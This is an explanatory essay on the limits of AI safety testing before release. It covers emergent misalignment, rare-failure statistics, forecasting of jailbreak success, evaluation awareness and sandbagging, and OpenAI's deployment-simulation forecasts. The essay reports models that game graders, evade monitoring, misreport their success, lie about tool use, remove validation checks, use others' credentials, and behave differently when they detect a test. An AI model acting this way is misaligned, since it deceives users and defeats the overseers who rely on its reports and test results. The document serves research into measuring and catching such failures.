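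Engineers in other fields use causal theory to predict what will happen in untested conditions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of car crash tests. Because physics relates force to mass and deceleration, a car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should also protect them at untested lower speeds. The paper then describes a hypothetical regulator who tests a talking toy with six requests, three of them dangerous. Only the dangerous requests contain the word "help". A toy that refused every request containing "help" would pass the test but still answer "provide instructions for building a bomb".

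The toy example shows that a test can fail to distinguish between two rules that have very different consequences in use. Stanovsky and colleagues conclude further that nobody can know whether a benchmark of any size is a guide to future behaviour. This goes too far, because a large random sample of the toy's real conversations would be good evidence about next week's conversations if children kept using it in the same way.

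### Equal scores, different models

A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data but behave differently in other settings. The data and the score don't determine which of these models the developer gets. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its usual name.

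The paper explains the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of cases grows at the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. Growth of 10% a day therefore fits both a transmission rate of 0.3 with a recovery rate of 0.2 and a transmission rate of 0.15 with a recovery rate of 0.05. In the standard model, the disease eventually infects about 58% of the population with the first pair of rates and about 94% with the second. More precise early counts would not distinguish the two, since both pairs predict the same early growth.

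D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same thing in neural networks. They trained models repeatedly with the same data and methods, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, among other things. The resulting models scored nearly the same on ordinary test data. The team then ran stress tests, each of which tests a model under one particular change in conditions. Models that read photographs of the retina differed in accuracy on pictures from a type of camera absent from training, and models that classified skin conditions differed across skin types. Language models varied in how much they relied on associations between gender and occupation.

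These networks were small by current standards, and larger ones may vary less. Simon and colleagues review evidence that networks trained in different ways come to represent data similarly, and more so as they improve, although the result depends on how researchers measure similarity. However, variation is harder to measure in very large models. D'Amour's team could train many copies and compare them, but a company that spends months on one very large training run sees only one of the models it might have produced and cannot directly measure how much the others would have differed.

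### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can expose differences that ordinary scores miss, sometimes unexpectedly. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. They then asked it about unrelated matters, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that praised the enslavement of humans by AI, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. This effect, which they called emergent misalignment, largely vanished when the requests in the training data gave a good reason for wanting flawed code, such as a class on computer security, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it.

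Other researchers soon found emergent misalignment elsewhere. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites experiments in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips produced it in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families of open models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports rates from 16.67% to 35% across several models and subjects. The experiments used different questions and scoring, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean a more misaligned model.

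In the most detailed account, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They tested each model on 44 prompts and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Wrong advice in any of the fields caused broad misalignment, while correct advice did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice, and it is harder to spot when checking training data by eye.

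To find out why, the team ran a sparse autoencoder on the model before and after fine-tuning. From its 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activation had risen most on the test prompts, then added each one to the original model. Ten had an especially strong effect on misalignment, and the strongest of these seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The team proposes that a model learns to represent many kinds of character from its pre-training text, and that training on bad answers strengthens a malicious one, which then affects answers on every subject.

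In a further experiment, the team rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, without showing it any examples, and it also became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number, which carries too little information to teach a new character in detail, so the model had probably learned the character already. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this more directly. It identifies the relevant directions in a model's activations before the model is made misaligned, then intervenes on them and, for comparison, on random directions.

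This explanation is an advance, but it came after the discovery and remains partial. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, most of the features with the largest changes had no obvious connection with misalignment. Pushing the misaligned Llama model towards honesty only reduced its misalignment rate from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%. Wang and colleagues could restore good behaviour by training on about 200 harmless examples, which does not require knowing the mechanism.

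Some of the results come close to prediction. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature sometimes became more active before their ordinary tests detected any misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's activations on test questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. But both teams already knew what kind of failure to look for, and Betley's team could not have used either method to learn that training on insecure code could cause misalignment.

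These rates also don't measure how often the problem occurs in deployment, because the researchers chose data that were consistently bad. When Wang and colleagues used natural data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Training on real coding tasks where the model could cheat did not produce broad misalignment, but it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight.

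### The case for a theory of learning

Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is nevertheless emerging, which they propose to call learning mechanics. Their evidence includes simplified networks whose training researchers can solve exactly, approximations that treat a network as infinitely wide, and laws such as scaling laws. In one practical success, developers choose how certain settings change with a network's width so that they can tune the learning rate on a small model and use it on a large one with little loss of performance.

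Near the bottom of a valley of curvature λ in the loss, each training step at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. In experiments that use the whole dataset at each step, the sharpest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value. Researchers can now explain mathematically why it stays there, but not yet why it rises in realistic networks.

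Sceptics reply that researchers have sought such a theory for decades, and that the systems it covers are primitive compared with a language model. Simon and colleagues answer that large networks have only recently given theorists good phenomena to study, that experiments on them are unusually easy to measure and repeat, and that other sciences also took decades. They agree that a theory of a whole language model will take a long time, but expect theories of its parts to be useful sooner. Nguyen is more cautious and points out that the same law of gravity governs a falling stone and the Moon, while few results in deep learning hold reliably in conditions very different from those in which researchers found them.

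A more basic objection is that theories of training work at too fine a scale to describe a model's behavior, which is what deployment depends on. Simon and colleagues largely accept this. They compare their own field to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They place physics furthest from psychology and hope that interpretability will connect the two.

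To be useful for a release decision, a theory would have to predict how often a model will behave in a given way, and how much that rate might change on inputs unlike the test set, from a description of the training data and method. It would also have to cover fine-tuning, so that a developer could calculate beforehand whether training on 6,000 examples of insecure code would change a model's answers about politics. Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect the field to be able to solve within a decade. None of them is to predict the rate of a particular behaviour, though solving some of them might help, such as deriving the exponents of scaling laws, describing the structure of natural data and defining a feature precisely.

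## Why tests before release miss behaviour

Without a theory that predicts how often a behaviour will occur, a developer has to estimate the rate by running the model and counting. The estimate can be wrong because the behaviour is too rare to appear in the sample, because the test prompts differ from what users will type, or because the model acts differently when it detects a test. More tests help with rare behaviours but do little about the other two problems.

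### Failures too rare to sample

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of requests, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance that n test requests produce no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean result, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, fewer than one in twenty runs of n tests would finish without a failure, so a developer who sees no failures in n tests can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. The earlier figure of up to 30,000 failures a day after 10,000 tests without a failure comes from this rule. The same service handles 100 million requests a day, so lowering that limit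 to one failure a day would take 300 million tests without a failure, equal to three days of its traffic.

The rule assumes that the developer notices every failure in the sample. Nobody can read 300 million answers, so developers usually have another language model grade them. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

The same formula gives the chance of catching a failure of known rarity. If a model fails once in ten million conversations, a service with 100 million a day will produce about ten failures daily. The chance that one million test conversations include at least one is

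1 − (1 − 0.0000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

A developer who ran a million tests would therefore have a more than 90% chance of missing this failure, and would need about 30 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing it. Ten failures a day would hardly matter if they were rude replies, but they would matter if each gave a user usable instructions for a weapon.

### Forecasting rare failures

A test that finds no harmful answers can still provide information about how likely a model is to give one. A model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a single answer to it shows a given behaviour. If a model answers a prompt harmfully once in 1,000 times and refuses the rest, the elicitation probability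 is 0.001, and the model will almost certainly pass a test that draws one answer. Researchers can estimate this probability by drawing many answers to the same prompt. When the behaviour is producing one specific sentence, they can calculate the probability directly from those the model gives to each token.

The team then studied how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of prompts increases. They used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics with which engineers estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. For large n, the method assumes that

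−ln Q(n) ≈ C/nᵏ

where the researchers estimate C and k from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set.

Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 10 produces the behaviour once in a million answers (10⁻⁶), and the most dangerous in 100 produces it once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the formula, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts. The most dangerous prompt in 1,000 should produce the behaviour about once in 460 answers, and the most dangerous in 10,000 about once in 60. A developer who had seen only refusals would learn that some users were likely to find a prompt that works fairly often.

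Jones and colleagues tried this with requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, fitted the formula to between 100 and 1,000 of them, and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Among forecasts of misuse from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were that close. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler method, which fitted a standard bell curve to all the test prompts instead of focusing on the extreme ones, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are the worse error here because they can lead a developer to release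 an unsafe model.

Most of these experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence. This takes little compute, but it misses the many other ways a model can word the same instructions. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the team drew at least 100 full answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. They correctly forecast in 75% of cases whether the most dangerous prompt would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast how often Claude would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions, with an average error of 5 percentage points, against 12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller, at 14 points against 18, when no test prompt had yet led the model to choose the bad option, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

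The method can also reveal a risk when no single prompt is likely to draw out a harmful answer. If users send a million prompts that each have a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

Drawing hundreds of answers to every prompt takes a lot of computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes an approach that needs less, called importance sampling. Researchers steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers so that these come up often. To correct for the steering, they weight each harmful answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the steered one. An answer that steering has made 10,000 times as likely therefore counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The estimate will usually be too low if the original model sometimes fails in ways that the steered copy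 seldom does.

The largest simulated deployment in the Jones experiments had 500,000 prompts, and most had fewer than 100,000, so a forecast for 100 million conversations would extrapolate far beyond the sizes the team tested. The test and "deployment" prompts also came from the same generator, so the results show that a developer can sometimes extrapolate from a small sample to a larger one of the same kind. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the prompts change, and they note that attackers adjust their requests once they see how a model responds.

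### Resistance is not frequency

Most safety tests use prompts that experts or programs wrote to provoke a failure, not a sample of ordinary requests. The result measures how well the model resists those prompts. How often it fails in use also depends on how common each kind of prompt is:

overall failure rate = sum over all kinds of prompt of (share of conversations × failure rate for that kind)

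A developer cannot tell from a red team's success rate how often attacks will succeed in deployment without knowing how many attackers there will be and what they will try. Suppose a red team's attacks succeed 20% of the time, attacks like these make up one conversation in 100,000, and the model fails on one ordinary request in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, attackers would cause 200 failures and everyone else about 10,000. The attacks' success rate is 2,000 times the failure rate on ordinary requests, yet attacks cause only about 2% of the failures. Those 200 may still matter more if the attackers are after something dangerous, so a developer who fears a single disastrous success has good reason to measure resistance.

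Jones and colleagues point out that a program searching for failures may find prompts so peculiar that no user would type them, or may miss a common failure because it searched the wrong kind of inputs.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, describes how the company tries to combine different kinds of evidence about whether a model behaves as its developers intend. When OpenAI finds that a model fails in some way, it often builds a fixed set of tasks to test for that failure in later models. Its current sets check, among other things, whether agents get around explicit restrictions, hide obstacles from users or exceed their permissions. Because the tasks stay the same, OpenAI can compare one model with the next and see whether an old problem has returned. But these sets cover only problems that somebody has already thought of.

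OpenAI looks for unwanted behaviour by giving AI agents a large amount of computing power and having them audit a model. An auditor can change the task or the environment, watch how the model responds and adapt its next attempt. These audits have found models using other people's credentials to finish a job, removing validation checks that blocked them, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. One such case proves that the model is capable of the behaviour, but it can't be used to estimate how often the behaviour occurs, because the auditor created the conditions on purpose and would probably have found more cases with more computing power or better access.

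Estimating how often a behaviour occurs in deployment requires something closer to a sample of the work people want done. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the AI research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. The sessions came from a public dataset and Transluce's own use, so these rates may not hold for coding agents in general.

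Real work also reveals failures that testers have not imagined. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave some staff a model trained to work for long periods and saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. It paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures, added monitoring of whole sessions and then restored limited access. The new tests should catch those failures next time, but they were written only after the failures had occurred, which suggests that a fixed test set will tend to lag behind the uses people find for a model.

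Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that competition makes this worse, because companies gain more from a better score on an established benchmark than from learning how their systems behave over time, and they have an incentive to manipulate benchmarks that matter commercially. One of their examples is Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during it.

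### Models that recognise a test

Language models can also behave differently during a test without anyone programming them to. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters to developers if the model then acts on a guess about what the testers want.

In an early measurement, researchers from the training programme MATS and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, examined whether nine leading models could distinguish tests from real use. They used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. On ordinary chats, which were harder, the best models scored 0.71 to 0.77 and people scored 0.81. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could also identify a test's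 purpose nearly half the time, in its own words and without a hint.

These models answered a direct question about whether they were being tested, which is different from raising the possibility themselves during a task. They also guessed "test" too often. A model that does this may mistake some real users for testers and so behave in deployment more as it does in tests.

OpenAI uses the term metagaming for reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or supervised when the task does not mention these things. It found that metagaming increased in its o3 model and later ones during reinforcement learning meant to improve their abilities. This may be because such training consists of graded tasks, so a model that works out what the grader checks will often earn a higher reward. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) state in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models'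 awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests.

The best-known evidence for this kind of effect comes from a study of covert actions that OpenAI and Apollo Research released in September 2025. Covert actions include lying, withholding information, secretly breaking rules and deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers trained two reasoning models to consult written rules against such behaviour before acting, then tested them in more than 180 environments. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

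The training also made the models mention more often in their chain of thought that they might be in a test. When the researchers edited the chain of thought, covert actions became more common if they removed these remarks and less common if they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving well because they suspect a test, though the experiment does not settle how much. The method is also somewhat artificial, because the models continue from text they might never have written. It still provides much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers altered the models' stated recognition of a test and saw their behaviour change.

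A model may recognise that it is being tested without saying so in its chain of thought. Anthropic has tried to detect this unstated recognition in the model's activations. The 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports the company's tests of that model, describes how researchers identified internal patterns associated with recognising a test and suppressed them while testing the model's conduct. Misaligned behaviour became more common in some of the tests. This supports the conclusion of the o3 study with a different method, but it does not show how often the model would misbehave in real use, because suppressing one pattern can disturb others.

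Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report treats the problem as unsolved. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and concedes that its ways of measuring this are imperfect. It is especially concerned about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, either because someone instructed it to or because a poor result would make its release more likely or its monitoring lighter. Anthropic is making its tests more realistic by basing scenarios on transcripts of its own staff's work. It also wants arguments for safety that do not depend on realistic tests, such as arguments based on monitoring after release.

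More capable models will probably be harder to test before release. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and concludes that later Astra models will always recognise when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. Two versions are weak evidence for "always", though OpenAI also expects that environments that seemed realistic to one generation may be easy for the next to identify as artificial.

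### When recognition makes a model look worse

Tests can make a model look less safe than it is in real use, even though one might expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI's December post reports an example from *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026). The study tested whether six models, acting as agents, respected warnings they met during a task, and compared the results with how the same models handled similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test.

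Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a comparison of test cases with real cases from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The success rate was 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test. The models' reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the difference. When a model correctly inferred that it should respect the warning, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. Some models instead thought the test was about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. That would make the warning a trick that the model should ignore, and models that reasoned this way succeeded 22.8% of the time.

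These figures alone would not prove that the guess caused the failure, since harder cases might cause both, so Hsu and Arnesen ran an experiment. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate. Telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation raised the rate substantially, and telling it the wrong purpose lowered it. This result is consistent with the o3 study if the models there correctly guessed that the testers were looking for dishonesty.

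Hsu and Arnesen could match test cases with real ones only approximately, so part of the gap may come from differences in difficulty. They also studied only six models from one company and one kind of decision. Even so, a developer correcting a test score for evaluation awareness could not assume that the model would behave worse in real use, and would first need to know what the model took the test to be about. The scores were still somewhat useful for choosing between models, because models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use.

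An Anthropic experiment gives a more extreme case of a model behaving worse when it is graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Richard Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on faulty tasks that encouraged cheating. The model refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but the researchers could get it to help by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. The experiment shows that training can make a model more likely to misbehave when it sees signs of a test, in which case a more obvious test would catch more of the misbehaviour. It does not show that released models do this, because Anthropic built this one to misbehave.

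### Why the remedies conflict

A developer can try to catch rare behaviour by generating millions of test prompts, but machine-written prompts are often unlike real ones, and models may recognise them as tests more easily. Prompts from real conversations are more representative, but few of them involve the rare or dangerous situations that the developer most wants to check. OpenAI replays real conversations with new models, a method called deployment simulation, and finds that models can still tell they are being tested from inconsistencies in simulated tool responses.

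Monitoring a model as staff use it avoids most of these problems but has limits of its own. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misconduct, that safeguards which block an action hide what the model would have done next, and that its researchers use models differently from other people. Rare failures also remain hard to catch, because staff produce much less traffic than the public. If staff held 100,000 conversations a day with a new model, it would take 300 days to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. After a public release with 100 million conversations a day, the same failure would probably occur within the first few hours.

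## How well forecasts match behaviour after release

Users' past conversations are a better guide than staff use to how a new model will behave after release, and a developer can rerun them with the model beforehand. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI used this method, called deployment simulation. It also compares the forecasts with the models' behaviour after release, a check developers seldom publish.

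### Replaying real conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Researchers take a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, running on software that resembles the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
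4. The researchers add any important discoveries to their list of known problems and write a fixed set of grading instructions for each one. A language model grades every reply, and the share it flags is the forecast for that problem.
5. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

They measure the size of a miss as a ratio:

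multiplicative error = the larger of (forecast ÷ observed rate) and (observed rate ÷ forecast)

If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 are both off by a factor of 1.5. Some samples contain no cases, so to avoid dividing by zero, the team adds half a case to each count and one to each sample size.

### Direction and size of the changes

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tested forecasts for the last three models, each covering 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of misalignment, such as inventing a tool's result.

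Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler ways of forecasting. The first was OpenAI's existing test of "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. This test covers nine of the harmful-content categories. The second assumed that each rate would match the previous model's.

Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses were for extremism, where the prompts had drawn no unsafe answers from any of the models and so could not indicate a change. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the prompts seven. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the prompts nine. A developer can't know before release which rates will change a lot, so the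 totals for all 27 cases, 20 correct for the simulation and 16 for the prompts, are probably a fairer guide to how much the simulation helps.

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some of these behaviours are nearly 100 times as common as others, so a forecast can achieve a high correlation just by getting their rough order right.

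Assuming no change is therefore the harder baseline to beat. For this comparison on GPT-5.4, the team scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count:

penalty = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

Here N is the number of sampled replies, K is the number that showed the behaviour and p is the forecast rate. The simulation had a lower penalty than the unchanged rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was not significantly lower (p-value 0.66). It did better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less.

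The average includes some very good and some very bad forecasts, as this selection from the results of Williams and colleagues shows. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
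| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. An assumption of no change would have missed this increase. The simulation also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose.

The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. This first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment the team knew of in ChatGPT traffic across the four releases. The team later ran its audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1 and found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have learned of it before release. But for GPT-5.4 the simulated rate was 1.7 per 100,000, which would have made the problem look almost gone. The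 real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast and three times the rate for GPT-5.2.

The audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misalignment. The team concludes that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, or some 20 cases in the sample. This conclusion assumes that the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times. The main evidence for that assumption is a test on calculator hacking, which was fairly common and already known to the team.

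### Forecasts revised after release

OpenAI's post describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning that the company recorded them before seeing the results. The team first registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Williams and colleagues state that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The team therefore couldn't have adjusted the April forecasts to fit the results, but these forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

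The March forecasts did worse, with no significant advantage over unchanged rates (p = 0.64) or over estimates from the challenging prompts (p = 0.13). The April forecasts initially showed a clear advantage over the challenging prompts (p = 0.006), but the evidence for it weakened after the team corrected two mistakes in its analysis (p = 0.047). The team says the corrected result should not count as confirmation because it made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The evidence that the method works as a true forecast is still weak.

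### Where the large errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because users send the new model different conversations or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the real product. To separate the two, the team also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release:

forecast ÷ observed rate = (rate on GPT-5.2's conversations ÷ rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations ÷ observed rate)

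GPT-5.4 wrote all the replies, and both rates in the first bracket come from simulations. Comparing them therefore measures the effect of using old conversations, which Williams and colleagues call prefix error. The second bracket compares a simulation with real use of the same model, which measures environment error. The two errors can partly cancel if one makes the estimate too high and the other makes it too low.

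Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real product. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem it says it has since corrected. This is encouraging, because a company can fix its software more easily than it can predict what people will ask.

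The choice of conversations still matters. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Sampling only the latest conversations might help, but OpenAI also changed its standing instructions during these periods, so not all of the variation came from users.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misalignment. These figures measure how closely the simulation copies the product, not how well it forecasts. OpenAI had changed the pipeline so much since its GPT-5.5 forecasts that it could not fairly compare them with what happened, so the fifth step failed for that release. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI compares one simulation with another. The predicted change between the models would be the same if the software halved both rates,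 so this comparison does not show that either rate is right.

### Whether models notice the simulation

Williams and colleagues checked whether a model would recognise the simulation as a test by giving GPT-5.2 finished transcripts and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Many traditional tests were easy to spot because they contained exam-style questions or asked for a file called solution.py. Some of the real conversations it mislabelled as tests came from people trying out the model or doing school assignments.

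The team also searched the models' chains of thought for metagaming and found it in 0.12% of real conversations and in 0.84% to 76.0% of transcripts from the traditional tests, depending on the kind of test. On every measure, the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

These simulations had GPT-5.2 continue its own earlier conversations, so the comparison doesn't show whether a new model would notice that an older one had written the previous replies. In an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant says that models tend to mention being tested when a tool fails unexpectedly, and suggests that this is why they mention it slightly less in simulation than in real use. A simulation in which tools always worked would be a little too easy a test, because Williams and colleagues note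 that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour.

### Simulating tools

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and the results depend on files, websites and accounts that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage that the developer wants to forecast. OpenAI instead used another language model to simulate the result of each tool call.

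The team tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions from its own staff. To make the results realistic, it gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. It then showed GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had them all, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

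This is a good result, but the original session helps most when the new model behaves much like the old one, and developers care more about cases where it behaves differently. In a later test for GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulated version won 42% of the comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge this time, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the simulator got worse.

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its staff used the model. Some of the replayed sessions came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this was an easier test than forecasting from an older model's sessions alone. OpenAI describes the absolute rate as low, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts it at about one coding task in 400.

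### Simulating the customer as well

OpenAI's method tests one reply at a time, while the Brazilian bank Nubank simulates whole conversations, with language models playing both the customer and the bank's tools. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank uses these simulations to choose which versions of its customer-service agents to try on real people. Two of the researchers work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator.

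One study compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions of an agent that handles card deliveries. A language model checked every conversation for five kinds of failure. The average failure rates in simulation correlated with the real ones at 0.74, and the simulator put five of the six pairs of versions in the right order. With only four versions, a random ordering would do at least as well one time in six. A simpler simulator, made by prompting a language model directly, ranked the best version as the worst.

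The simulated customers were not very lifelike. They typically wrote 111 words over six messages, compared with 19 words over three for real customers. Staff who knew the subject correctly identified 42 of 50 real conversations and 35 of 50 simulated ones. Since the simulator also stands in for the bank's internal systems, it can't reveal faults in them.

Nubank then used more than 16,000 simulated conversations to compare 29 configurations of a newer agent. It chose an open model, Qwen3.5, and improved its instructions after the simulation exposed a weakness in looking up information. In a live trial, the share of customers who finished without asking for a person was 8.82 percentage points higher than with the existing model, and customer satisfaction did not change significantly. The simulation helped Nubank find a good candidate without exposing customers to the weaker ones. But the live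 trial did not include the rejected configurations, so it can't show whether the chosen one was the best. Nubank also made no numerical forecast to check against the 8.82 points.

### A public substitute for private conversations

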